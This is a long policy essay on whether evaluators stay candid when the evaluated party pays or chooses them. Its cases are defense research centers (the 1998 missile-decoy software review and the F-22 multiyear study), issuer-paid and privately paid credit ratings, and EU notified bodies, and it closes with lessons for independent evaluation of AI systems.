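The case for the centers assumes that people who feel secure will report bad news. The regulation encourages long relationships partly to help a center keep its objectivity and independence. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the centers' standing as honest brokers at least as much to their insulation from their customers as to their insulation from industry. The Air Force also wanted RAND to be physically far from Washington, so that officers wouldn't interrupt the research with routine requests.

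Long-term agreements can protect independence because a center whose agreement will almost certainly be renewed, whatever it reports, has little to gain by flattering its sponsor. Five years also gives the sponsor time to see that an unwelcome report was right, or to forget it. And a center that has studied the same weapons for decades knows where to look for problems, which an outside firm on a six-month contract may not.

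Renewal has been very likely for many centers. RAND has run Project Air Force since 1946, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Federal law allows agencies to renew these contracts without competition. Every year since 1993, Congress has also barred the Defense Department from establishing new centers, so the department can't easily replace one it dislikes with a more agreeable one. Still, more than 60 Defense Department centers had lost their status as federally funded research centers by 1995, although most of those organizations carried on in another form.

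The opposing view is that a center with one main sponsor has too much to lose by displeasing it. The limits that keep the center independent of industry also make it harder to find other clients. In the earlier example, an adverse report lowered the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, which made shading worth $1.8 million. If renewal is worth $150 million to a center, a drop of only 1.2 points creates the same temptation. For a nonprofit, that value is mostly its staff's jobs and its own survival, but people can care about those as much as about profit. The threat is credible, since the Army dissolved one of its centers in 1961 to remove the director.

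Job security also does not prevent the gradual drift toward a client's view that Moore and colleagues described in auditors. It may even encourage this drift, because staff spend years working with the sponsor's people and data on the sponsor's problems. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a successful center as committed to its sponsor's objectives, though not always to its policies. Such a center can still criticize its sponsor a good deal. For example, an analyst can tell the Air Force that a bomber is a poor way to destroy a target, but may be slower to ask whether the Air Force should have the mission at all.

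The ban on organizational conflicts of interest doesn't ensure that the centers are independent of their sponsors, because the regulation evidently doesn't count dependence on the sponsor as a conflict. According to Gallo, GAO reviewed the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers in 2019 and found that each handled conflicts of interest as the rules require. This finding is reassuring about the centers' ties to industry, but it's weak evidence that they tell the department what it doesn't want to hear.

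Critics of the long contracts have mostly complained that a center without competitors will be expensive or complacent. The Professional Services Council, a trade association whose members could take over some of the work, argues that private systems engineering firms can now be just as free of conflicts of interest. After Congress began pressing for more competition in 1998, the Department of Energy tried it. In 2009 the department reported that in most cases the new contractors had not outperformed the old ones overall. A single competition took about 18 months of the department's staff time and cost each bidder an estimated $3 million to $5 million. These results are a fair argument against frequent rebidding, but they don't show whether contractors with secure contracts had been more candid.

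The government has also come to want quick answers from the centers, which can conflict with keeping them at a distance. The 1990 regulation may have been the first official text to list quick response among their purposes, and the rewritten version still does. Some officials value the centers chiefly for this, because competitive contracts take months to award. Answering quickly makes a center more useful and so perhaps more secure, but it also brings back some of the routine requests that the Air Force had hoped to keep away from RAND.

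## When did federally funded centers bend to their sponsors, and when did they resist?

In 1998 the Pentagon's missile defense program asked five scientists at federally funded centers whether a contractor's software could tell a warhead from the decoys around it. It gave them two months to answer, using data already available. Their review mostly supported the contractor and helped the government decide to stay out of a fraud lawsuit. Inquiries by GAO, MIT and the Pentagon later produced an unusually full account of how the scientists worked. Those from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory said nobody had pressed them for a particular conclusion. But the program had chosen the group and set the question, and the agency above it controlled the documents that outsiders needed to check the work.

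### The missile software review

An attacker can release balloons and other decoys alongside a warhead, so an interceptor has to distinguish the warhead from them. The software, written by the contractor TRW, extracted a few numerical features from each object's infrared signal. It compared these with the features expected of a warhead and each type of decoy, then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. In June 1997 a sensor built by Boeing, TRW's prime contractor, observed a mock warhead and nine decoys in space. TRW later ran its software on the recorded signals and reported that the software had picked out the warhead.

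A TRW engineer, Nira Schwartz, had already tested a planned addition to the software and told the company that it didn't work. TRW fired her in March 1996. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, and later added allegations about the 1997 flight. The Justice Department had to decide whether to join her suit. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), the fullest public account of the reviews, cites officials who said that fewer than 10% of such cases succeed without the department.

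Nichols Research, a company that already helped the program office oversee Boeing's work, did the first review and concluded that the software met its requirements. A Pentagon criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective about a project it was helping to run, and asked for an independent panel. The program office turned to a standing advisory group, the Phase One Engineering Team, which drew its members from federally funded centers. The group's director chose three centers and asked them for suitable people. Two came from Lincoln Laboratory, two from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Aerospace Corporation.

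Program officials took the panel's independence largely on trust, telling GAO that they had relied on the federal rules and sponsoring agreements that govern the centers. GAO also consulted officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society, who thought a contested question called for a panel that included both critics and supporters. They regarded this panel's members as "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the program. The official who had ordered the review said he could have assembled a mixed panel but wanted people who already knew the subject. That was a reasonable way to save time, but the review still took about eight months.

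The two reviews tested different parts of TRW's claim.

| | Nichols | Phase One team |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Installed TRW's own code and checked it line by line | Wrote its own versions of the critical functions |
| Signals | 48 simulated cases, none from the flight | About a third of the flight's signals, after Boeing and TRW had processed them |
| Expected features | Exact knowledge of each simulated object | Built from 200 of the 1,000 simulations TRW had run |
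| Result | Met the requirement in 45 of 48 cases | Essentially matched TRW's reported results |

Nichols had TRW's software and the raw flight signals but never ran the software on them. Its engineers told GAO that they could have done so within two weeks of receiving all the information they needed. The Phase One team started with flight signals that the contractors had selected and cleaned, then compared them with expectations drawn from the contractor's simulations. This could show that TRW had done its calculations correctly, but not whether the signals and expectations used in them were sound. An evaluator who reruns an AI developer's scoring program on answers the developer selected faces much the same limitation.

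GAO concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim about the flight. A member of the Phase One team defended its use of the contractors' data by saying that Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw signals or using the wrong expectations. But the criminal investigator had questioned the expectations. They had changed between TRW's first and second analyses of the flight, and the investigator suspected that TRW had adjusted them to make the software look successful. TRW blamed the change on a faulty module that filled gaps in the signals, and the team accepted this explanation. Godfrey (2007), in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, found the explanation mostly plausible but added that only rerunning the simulations could have confirmed it.

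The team also analyzed signals from the same 17 seconds of the flight as TRW had. Critics believed that up to 11 more seconds were usable and would have led the software to identify a decoy as the warhead. Godfrey, a Pentagon-appointed investigator, had colleagues examine the raw recordings, and they found about seven more useful seconds. He relied on Boeing's own report for the finding that the software still ranked the warhead first in that period, although its estimate for one decoy rose sharply near the end.

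The team disclosed several weaknesses, including that the gap-filling module could do more harm than good and that performance could fall sharply if the expected features were wrong. But its summary described the software as well designed and working properly, which Godfrey called "overly generous." The team also left out the condition of the sensor. The sensor had run too warm, suffered from electrical noise, and registered false targets at more than 200 times the rate Boeing's requirement allowed. The Lincoln authors replied that the sensor had still produced adequate data and that the report's readers, about ten people, knew of the problems. Godfrey agreed, but thought the report should have discussed them.

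The team predicted that the software would succeed in its next planned flight if the objects deployed as expected. No flight tested this prediction, because Boeing became the program's lead contractor and chose a rival company's interceptor. Justice relied mainly on the team's review and the other technical review when it declined to join the lawsuit in March 1999. It also took advice from an Army command, but that advice was only partly independent because it cited the same two reviews.

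If this was a case of bending, the sponsor influenced the review mainly by limiting its scope. The head of the missile defense agency wrote at the time that the scope was "narrowly defined to provide confidence" to the program's manager that the software would perform. The criminal investigator asked for a wider study that would also check whether the software met every contract requirement. Officials refused, saying that this was a question about the whole system. In 2000 the investigator's office recommended a second independent team, and the agency's director replied that the matter had received enough study.

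Money seems a weaker explanation. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory without a fee, and the Defense Department awards the contract without competition, so an adverse report on one subcontractor's software was unlikely to cost MIT much. The scientists might have been as generous to a contractor they had met through another client. They knew the field and its difficulties, and they judged the software as an early experiment. The program's leaders, however, said the flight had shown that the system could discriminate, a claim Godfrey found too broad for the evidence.

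### How secrecy blocked a check

In 2000, MIT professor Theodore Postol began accusing the program and its contractors of misrepresenting the 1997 flight. The following year, he told MIT's president that the Phase One report was fraudulent. Postol was working from a draft from which an investigator had removed words, equations and graph labels, and the gaps led to mistakes. For example, he argued that the flight data contained no oscillation of the kind the team claimed to have found. Godfrey found that the oscillation was there, but that nobody could have recognized it from graphs without scales. Secrecy therefore protected the report from its critics and also kept them from discovering their own mistakes.

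MIT opened an inquiry in March 2002. Edward Crawley, the professor who conducted it, had a security clearance that let him read the full report. In his first draft, he found no grounds for a formal investigation. After hearing Postol's objections, he concluded that six questions remained open, including why the team had used only part of the data and said nothing about the sensor. He recommended an investigation, though he had not found misconduct.

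MIT planned to appoint outside investigators with security clearances. In May 2003 the Missile Defense Agency, successor to the agency that had commissioned the review, refused them access to the documents. It argued that GAO and the FBI had already found no fraud, and that the government had declined to give a court some of the same material. The court had dismissed Schwartz's lawsuit that February, partly because it lacked that material. MIT objected in vain that the earlier federal inquiries had not answered its six questions. GAO, for example, had not repeated the team's analysis and said it could not vouch for the analysis's accuracy. After refusing access, the agency ruled that MIT's own inquiry report contained secrets and ordered the university to lock up every copy. *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006) counted 33 months between the refusal and the start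 of an investigation.

The eventual compromise let the Pentagon investigate. Godfrey ran the research office of the Air Force, which sponsored Lincoln Laboratory. The outside adviser, Norman Augustine, was a retired industry executive who had worked with several of the organizations involved and had served on MIT's board. Augustine disclosed these ties and fairly pointed out that missile defense has only one customer, so almost anyone who understands it has worked for that customer or its suppliers.

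Godfrey and Augustine interviewed 49 people, obtained the classified files and had specialists repeat some of the team's calculations. In January 2007 Godfrey cleared the Lincoln scientists of research misconduct and criticized the Pentagon for the delay. By then, one key participant had died and many others had moved on or forgotten details.

The verdict settles only part of the question about sponsors, because it covers only misconduct, defined as intentional, knowing or reckless fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Honest error and differences of opinion don't count, so a captured evaluator could easily avoid misconduct. Godfrey also treated the narrow scope as the agency managers' decision and didn't fault the scientists for it. This was fair to the two people accused, but it left nobody responsible for the questions left out of the review. The critics were not persuaded, and an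 article in The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, still accused the team of removing data that pointed to different conclusions.

Even GAO's inquiry drew a complaint about its scope. Ghoshroy (2005), its lead technical analyst, wrote to a member of Congress that GAO's lawyers had steered the inquiry away from whether the contractors had falsified results. The published report addressed whether they had disclosed the main results and limitations to the program office. Ghoshroy also wrote that one lawyer had blocked efforts to answer whether the Phase One team was independent. GAO denied the accusations and offered other explanations. Its report describes how the program office satisfied itself that the team was independent, and includes the "insiders" criticism, but gives no judgment of its own. *Missile Defense* (2002), a companion GAO report written for another member of Congress, acknowledged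 that nobody had independently verified the contractors' claims about telling warheads from decoys.

### The F-22 and the president's board seats

In 2006, the Air Force wanted to buy 60 F-22 fighters under a single multiyear contract. The law allowed this only if it would cost substantially less than buying the planes year by year. The Congressional Budget Office told a Senate subcommittee that the Air Force had proposed the contract before completing the required analysis, and that the Defense Department then asked the Institute for Defense Analyses to do it. The Institute, which runs federally funded centers for the Pentagon, was therefore testing a decision its sponsor had already announced.

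The Air Force had estimated savings of 5% to 7%, or roughly $400 million to $500 million. The Institute estimated only 1.8% to 2.2%, with a minimum of $225 million, according to *Substantiating Substantial Savings* by POGO, a watchdog group that opposed the deal. GAO used the same $225 million figure in its testimony that July and noted that the percentage was far below the usual estimate for multiyear contracts.

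The study still helped the plane's supporters. POGO's *Preying On The Taxpayer* explained that the Institute had examined only one of the law's six requirements, the one about savings. But the Institute's report ended with two unsigned Pentagon budget exhibits asserting that the deal met all six, and Lockheed, which built the F-22, cited them as the Institute's own conclusions. The narrow assignment and confusing appendix made an unwelcome estimate look like an endorsement, even though nobody had changed the estimate.

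Meanwhile, the Institute's president, retired admiral Dennis Blair, sat on the board of EDO, which made a missile launcher for the F-22. Three senior senators asked for an independent review, and the DOD Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* followed in November 2006. The inspector general found that Blair had broken the Institute's conflict-of-interest standards by not stepping aside despite his seats on the boards of two defense subcontractors, but that this had "no impact" on the study, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Just a Faux Pas* reported. Blair had already left EDO's board that summer and resigned from the Institute in September.

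The low savings estimate supports the finding of no impact, since a study written to help EDO would more likely have backed the Air Force's figure. This evidence is not conclusive, because a disinterested team might have estimated even lower savings or objected to the appended exhibits. The case also exposed a gap in the rules protecting the centers. They kept the Institute itself out of the weapons business, but its president had a personal stake in that business and decided for himself when to step aside.

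The affair prompted the Defense Department to tighten its policy in January 2007. The new version made centers address gifts, outside work and financial interests. It also required yearly financial statements from everyone who could influence findings that might affect outside interests.

GAO's *Federal Research* (2008) examined eight centers under four departments. Defense and Energy told their centers which personal conflicts of interest to guard against, while Homeland Security and Health and Human Services did not. The company running Health and Human Services' only center required about 20% of its employees to report possible conflicts and let the others decide whether they had anything to report. The company's rule concerned conflicts with its own interests.

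Oversight also varied by department. Congress capped centers' work only at the Defense Department, and only Health and Human Services had no separate yearly research plan for its center. The departments sometimes borrowed practices from one another but had no regular way to share them. GAO recommended clearer conflict-of-interest rules at the two departments that lacked them, and both agreed. It also recommended a permanent forum for exchanging methods. Three of the four departments agreed, and Health and Human Services said it would consider the idea.

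None of these changes would have altered the missile software review. They deal with employees who might profit from a company's success, and nobody showed that the reviewers had such an interest. Ghoshroy did allege a different kind of conflict, that TRW's software drew on ideas developed at Lincoln Laboratory with government money. If so, two of the reviewers were judging software based partly on their own laboratory's work, which a financial statement would not reveal.

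Some contract terms may even increase the sponsor's influence. The Department of Energy pays some of its centers extra for good performance and can reward them with longer contracts. By 2008, the operator of Sandia National Laboratories had gained ten additional years this way. Such rewards make sense for a laboratory that has to build something on time, but they make the income of a center that evaluates its sponsor's projects depend on the opinion of people it may need to criticize. The Defense Department generally avoids these rewards.

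### What made candor possible?

The centers have contradicted their sponsors on larger matters than the price of fighters. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, their long-range and strategic studies in the 1950s sometimes challenged established military policy, which brought the centers to public attention. Such work never occupied more than 1% of their staff. Sponsors may have tolerated it more easily because it didn't threaten their immediate projects. The same history describes a recurring conflict in which the centers wanted freedom to pursue their research and the sponsors wanted results they could use at once.

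Outside scrutiny made candor easier in the F-22 case. Congress had required the analysis by law, and both GAO and the Congressional Budget Office were examining the same proposal. If the Institute had endorsed savings of 7%, other analysts with access to the costs could have challenged the figure within weeks, so an inflated estimate would have been risky even for an evaluator eager to please. The missile software reviewers faced no comparable scrutiny, because their report was secret and few readers could have repeated the work.

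A center's willingness to criticize may also depend on the kind of question it is asked. Lincoln Laboratory, whose scientists had written a generous summary of TRW's software, also analyzed how precisely Boeing's sensor measured infrared radiation and found large errors, as experts hired by GAO noted. An analyst can report a measurement error as a number without judging anyone's honesty, while deciding whether software "works properly" leaves more room for sympathy. The Phase One team was frank about particular faults and generous mainly in its overall verdict. This pattern suggests that readers should trust a center's detailed findings more than its summary, though it rests on only two studies.

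A second client can also widen the range of questions a center studies, because a program manager can't simply decline to ask a question when Congress orders a study of it. In fiscal 2008, two Defense Department centers carried out 16 studies that Congress had requested, even though the department's own programs and offices still supplied nearly all of the money.

### What the cases leave out

These cases are public because people outside the centers persisted. Schwartz sued, an investigator refused to accept the first review, Postol pursued the matter for years, and members of Congress demanded answers. Most center studies have no such opponents. An analyst who drops a warning from a summary, or never proposes a test that might embarrass the sponsor, leaves little for an investigator to find. Godfrey had access to the classified files and could establish what the scientists had omitted,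 but still had to rely heavily on their explanations of why.

Secrecy can also hide resistance. A general may abandon a bad project because of a blunt classified report, and nobody outside would hear of it. The known cases therefore don't reliably show how often centers bent to their sponsors or resisted them. Calculating a rate would require counting all the centers' studies, including those that nobody disputed.

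A case history also can't show what would have changed with a different payer. The Phase One team had a tight deadline, limited data and a narrow question, and an evaluator paid by Congress might have written much the same report under those constraints.

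## What happened when bond issuers paid for their own credit ratings?

There is much better statistical evidence on credit ratings than on secret studies of missile software. Agencies grade thousands of similar debts on one scale, and some of the borrowers later default, so researchers can check whether whole groups of ratings were too generous. For one agency, they could also compare the ratings it gave with those its own model supported.

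A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. The scale runs from AAA, the safest grade, down through AA, A and BBB to BB and below, with smaller steps called notches in between. BBB is the lowest "investment grade." Three agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, issue about 98% of US ratings, according to an estimate in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

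Until about 1970 the agencies sold their ratings to investors. *How do the rating agencies earn their living?* gives several likely reasons why they began charging issuers instead. Photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them. The agencies may also have belatedly realized that issuers needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated institutions and would pay for them. The Penn Central railroad's unexpected bankruptcy may have made issuers keener to have someone vouch for them, though the same text points out that it should have made investors keener to pay as well.

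By then, regulators had for decades restricted which bonds financial institutions could hold. These rules came to cover banks, insurers, pension funds and others, and many referred to ratings, so an issuer without a good rating lost a large group of buyers. The rules also gave buyers a reason to welcome a high rating even if they doubted it, because it let them buy bonds that paid more interest. The Senate subcommittee concluded that these legal requirements pressured the agencies to inflate ratings.

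### How a bank got a AAA rating

Most of the ratings that failed in the 2008 crisis were on securities built from other debts. A bank pooled mortgages, or bonds backed by mortgages, and sold claims on the pool's income in slices called tranches. Holders of the senior tranche are paid first, and holders of the junior tranches take the first losses. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) applies this method to a pool of bonds or loans.

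Suppose a pool contains ten equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a defaulted loan pays nothing. A senior tranche covering 70% of the pool loses money only if at least four loans default. The chance of that is about 1.3% if the loans default independently, but 10% if they all default together. The tranche's safety therefore depends heavily on how correlated the defaults are, which an analyst has to estimate.

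The agency simulated a pool's losses and looked for a loss rate, *s*, so high that losses would reach it only with a tiny probability, *D*:

P(loss rate ≥ s) = D

Each grade had its own *D*, and AAA had the smallest. If *s* was 35%, the junior tranches had to be large enough to absorb losses of 35%, and roughly the other 65% of the deal could be AAA. Investors accepted a lower return on AAA debt, so the bank wanted the AAA share to be as large as possible.

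*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how banks obtained ratings for their deals. A bank could run the agency's software for free, so it often knew the probable result before it asked for a rating. It sent an outline of the deal to one or more agencies, where a business manager passed it to the analysts. The pool of assets was often still incomplete, so the analysts had to work from a projection of its contents. The bank and the agency might then negotiate over the assumptions. If they couldn't agree, the bank could change the deal or pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. Prospectuses typically made the sale conditional on particular grades from particular agencies, so an agency that insisted on a lower grade risked losing the job.

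This is close to the model by Bolton and colleagues, in which the agency earns its fee only if the issuer likes the rating. But real banks with the software could also check pools in advance and look for ones whose risk the formula understated. Even an unbiased formula would then give ratings that were too high on average, because banks would bring the agency the deals that the formula overrated.

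### The downgrades

Moody's and S&P began downgrading mortgage securities in mid-2007, first by the hundred and then by the thousand. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz counted 36,346 Moody's-rated tranches downgraded in 2007 and 2008. Moody's had given a AAA grade to more than half of the structured securities it rated. The downgrades led to further sales because some owners could not keep assets that had lost investment grade.

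After reading the agencies' internal documents, the Senate subcommittee called inaccurate AAA ratings a key cause of the financial crisis. It said one significant cause of the inaccuracy was that the Wall Street firms that wanted the ratings paid for them. Other causes included the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from banks, poor models and too few staff. S&P and Moody's later settled government lawsuits over their ratings from this period. Neither the subcommittee's list of causes nor the settlements establish how much of the error came from the agencies' wish to please clients.

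The documents contained less direct evidence than one might expect that rating agencies had compromised their standards to please issuers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had examined more than two million emails. In the most quoted one, an analyst who thought her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct about the emails, and looked at the ratings instead.

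### An agency that overrode its own model

Griffin and Tang obtained one major agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They built a simple simulation using the agency's assumptions about each pool. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model (1 would be a perfect match), so the agency's model was fairly standard. But the AAA share the model calculated had a correlation of only 0.49 with the AAA share the agency granted.

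In 84% of the adjustments, the agency favored the issuer by granting a larger AAA share than its model supported. On average, the AAA share rose by 12.1 percentage points, or about $60 million more AAA-rated debt on a $500 million deal. For the fifth of deals that did worst in the model, the agency granted an AAA share of 69.4%, compared with the 42.6% the model allowed. For the fifth that did best, the agency granted 85.3%, almost exactly what the model allowed.

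The evidence counts against an innocent explanation for this pattern, which is that the model sometimes gave results that were too low by mistake and careful analysts corrected the lowest results most. The usual reasons for a correction, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, didn't explain the adjustments. Good corrections should also have made the ratings more accurate, but in the version published in 2012, Griffin and Tang found that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades.

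The agency had also relaxed its definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only its default-rate standard for AA. New deals then began to meet the AAA standard almost exactly, while follow-up reports on older deals still used the looser standard. That looks more like a change of policy than a response to new information about the housing market. Given both departures, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. The 2009 draft estimated the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion across the sample.

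These data come from only one agency and don't show why it acted as it did. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* adds evidence about motive by comparing Moody's with S&P. If banks had merely shopped among honest agencies, as in Skreta and Veldkamp's theory, a AAA grade from both should have indicated lower risk, because two separate judgments would have agreed. Investors paid extra for tranches with both ratings, but those tranches defaulted more often than tranches with only one of the two. The agencies disagreed considerably about the risks in a pool but typically approved AAA tranches of the same size. Each tended to allow a larger AAA tranche than its model supported when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. They seem to have been matching each other's offers to the client.

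According to summaries in later research, Becker and Milbourn argued that competition had lowered the quality of ratings, and Efing and Hau linked inflated ratings to business ties between issuer and agency. The finding on competition suggests that more evaluators may not mean better evaluations. When an organization chooses its own evaluator, a new competitor gives it another place to take its business.

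### Were the models simply wrong?

The agencies' main defense was that almost nobody saw the crash coming. S&P's president said that homeowners, banks, regulators and investors had all missed it. This defense has a lot of merit. Griffin and Tang cite work showing that valuing a CDO requires great confidence in inputs that nobody knows precisely. In the ten-loan example, changing one assumption raised the risk to the senior tranche almost eightfold. A national fall in house prices also makes many loans fail at once. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities backed by first mortgages or home-equity loans accounted for 64% of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008. An error about housing would produce that concentration regardless of who paid for the ratings.

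Some mistakes were more ordinary, such as a coding error that the Financial Times found in Moody's model for one exotic product. S&P admitted to a few errors of its own. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings until 2005, blamed several factors for the agencies' failure to judge new kinds of mortgage, beginning with weak oversight by the SEC (*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, 2010). Issuers had also been paying since the early 1970s without a failure on this scale, so payment alone can't explain the timing.

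But a faulty model can't explain why the agency rated more debt AAA than its model's results justified. Random errors would have gone up and down about equally often, but five in six adjustments went up. The crash also can't explain why the agency had applied its AA standard to AAA debt for the ten years before it.

Each explanation probably accounts for a different part of the failure. If the agency had followed its model and its own standards, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, which is still investment grade. Buyers could have seen from that rating that the debt was not among the safest in the world, but not that a collapse was coming. Payment by issuers may also have affected the models, because an agency whose clients prefer a lenient formula has little reason to spend money on finding out whether it is too lenient. Studies of the adjustments can't measure this effect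 because they take the model's output as their starting point.

### The proposal to assign raters

Coffee (2010) argued that regulators could not remove the agencies' conflicts of interest piece by piece. One alternative he set out was to have subscribers pay for ratings again, so that agencies would have to compete for investors' favor. Congress instead focused on two other features of the market in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

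One part of the act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and find other measures of creditworthiness, according to CLMR's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*. Fewer buyers would then need bonds with a particular rating.

Another part, section 939F, covered who chose the rating agency. In May 2010 the Senate passed Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board pick the agency to rate each new structured security. The final law told the SEC to study the idea first. According to the text in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), the SEC was then to set up a system that stopped the issuer, sponsor or underwriter from selecting the agency for the initial rating. It had to use the Senate's design unless it found an alternative would serve investors and the public better.

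A December 2012 study by SEC staff drew on 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, JD Supra reported. According to the law firm Orrick, the study compared three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC program for structured ratings, and new ways of paying agencies. The staff chose none of them and recommended a roundtable. Inside Mortgage Finance interpreted this as doubt about the proposal in *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The roundtable took place on 14 May 2013, according to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, and the SEC never set up the proposed assignment board. The SEC's list of *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, which runs to April 2026, includes no later study of assignment.

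No single decision seems to have killed the idea. The staff were unsure, the industry was opposed, and the law let the SEC look for something better. The Structured Finance Association (2021), an industry body, was still arguing against assignment eight years after the roundtable. It said that a board would replace one conflict with another, give government control over a vital market, substitute a few people's judgment for that of many investors, and probably make service worse. The last objection is a serious one, because an agency that gets its share of work regardless of quality has less reason to do the work well. A board could respond by sending more deals to agencies with a record of accurate ratings, but it would have to wait years for enough defaults to show which agencies those were.

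The SEC returned to the question of payment shortly before the pandemic, when two of its advisory committees were examining the agencies' business models, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020). Issuers still choose and pay for most public ratings.

### When the investor wants a high rating

The main dispute in 2025 and 2026 has been about ratings that investors pay for. A private letter rating goes only to the party that bought it, and the contract restricts who else may see it. US life insurers use these ratings for loans and bonds that don't trade publicly. Their privately rated holdings grew about tenfold after 2017, to $478 billion in 2025, according to *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper.

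Insurers want high ratings because state regulators use them to decide how much capital an insurer must set aside against losses. Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, but the states kept ratings in theirs. An insurer holding a $100 million bond must set aside about $1.5 million if the bond is rated BBB, and more than twice that if it is rated BB+, the highest rating below investment grade. In this market the investor pays for the rating but has much the same interest in a high one as an issuer would. Policyholders and regulators are the ones who depend on the rating being accurate.

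Drexler and Polacek tested whether insurers bought private ratings for confidentiality, as insurers say, or for the grades. In 2017 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, proposed new capital charges that would raise some insurers' requirements more than others'. A wish for confidentiality should have affected both groups about equally, but the insurers facing the larger increases turned to private ratings more.

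Privately rated bonds also defaulted more often than comparable publicly rated ones, as if their ratings were about one notch too high overall and three notches too high among investment-grade bonds. They paid 1.26 percentage points more interest, but Drexler and Polacek attribute a substantial part of that to the difficulty of reselling them, which a rating isn't meant to measure. Treating all the extra interest as hidden default risk would greatly overstate the rating inflation.

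Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School reached a similar estimate of two to three notches. They found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated assets of the same grade, though loss rates were still below 1% (The Royal Gazette, *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, June 2026). Correcting the ratings would require insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital.

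KBRA, one of three agencies that issue most of the private ratings, published a rebuttal by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). They pointed out that the Columbia study counted accounting write-downs, ignored their size, and inferred the gap in notches instead of observing it. They also said that its strongest results came from bonds below investment grade, only about 10% of the privately rated total, and that the missing capital was about 0.5% of what the industry holds. KBRA has an obvious stake, but these criticisms are reasonable. Drexler and Polacek answer some of them by reporting defaults and finding the larger gap among investment-grade bonds. They don't answer the point about scale, and both studies rely on insurers' regulatory filings.

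The regulators had found something similar when NAIC staff compared 109 securities they had graded with the private ratings the same securities later received. The private ratings averaged three notches higher. After the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew the report for "further editorial work" and has not published a new version. *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (Harris and Healy, 2025) reports that the Bank for International Settlements also warned that private ratings might be inflated.

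In 2024 the NAIC gave its staff the power to challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. Drexler and Polacek say the power took effect in January 2026, while KBRA says its start was delayed. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reported that the NAIC cited the power in September 2026, when Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned its supervision. The power leaves insurers free to choose their rater, but it gives rating agencies reason to expect that their ratings may be reviewed.

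### What carries over to AI evaluation

The banks' main advantage was that they could hire a different rating agency next time, and an AI developer that hires its own evaluator can do the same. Repeat business may matter even more to AI evaluators than it did to rating agencies, because evaluators have so few potential clients. Developers can also often run a published test before the official evaluation, much as banks ran the agencies' software. They may then improve the system's score more than its safety, even without the evaluator's help.

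The history of required ratings is a warning for governments that require a favorable report before an AI system can be used. Suppose a law bars a ministry from launching a benefits system until an outside evaluator approves it. The developer wants approval to sell the system, and the ministry wants it to launch. Having the ministry pay the evaluator instead of the developer would then change little, just as private ratings have not become strict when insurers pay for them. Having the evaluator chosen by someone who gains nothing from approval would matter more.

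The evidence will be much harder to collect for AI, because AI failures are harder to count than missed bond payments. Someone whose claim an AI system wrongly refuses may never learn that the system was at fault. AI evaluators also have no common rating scale like AAA to BBB. Griffin and Tang could detect the adjustments only because the agency had a formal model, kept its results, and rated hundreds of similar deals. To repeat their study on AI evaluators, a researcher would need the score from a fixed test, each evaluator's final verdict, and a count of later failures.

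## What happened when manufacturers chose and paid their own certifiers in Europe?

A company can't sell a breast implant in the European Union without a certificate from a notified body, a licensed certifier that the company chooses and pays. This differs from bonds, which a company can sell without a rating, though to fewer buyers.

The system dates from the 1980s, when the EU wanted to make products easier to sell across borders. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that EU law sets the essential safety requirements for a type of product, and European standards organizations write the technical details. The manufacturer puts a CE mark on the product to show that it complies, and can then sell it throughout the EU. The manufacturer can decide for itself that a low-risk product complies, but it needs a notified body to confirm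 that a riskier one does. Notified bodies are certifiers, so called because the member state where each is based notifies the European Commission that it is competent.

For medical devices such as implants, a notified body inspects the manufacturer's quality-control system, examines the product's design file, and returns periodically to check that the manufacturer still follows the approved system.

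A CE certificate is a pass rather than a grade like a credit rating, and it has the same legal effect whichever body issues it. Suppose one body charges €30,000 for the checks the law requires, while another charges €40,000 and also makes surprise visits and compares the factory's purchases with its output. Either certificate lets the manufacturer sell in the same market, so even an honest manufacturer has a reason to choose the cheaper body, and a dishonest one has a much stronger reason. The bodies could end up doing only the legal minimum even if no client asks for leniency. The main deterrent is the risk that injured users will sue a careless certifier, and a French manufacturer's fraud eventually tested how strong that deterrent is.

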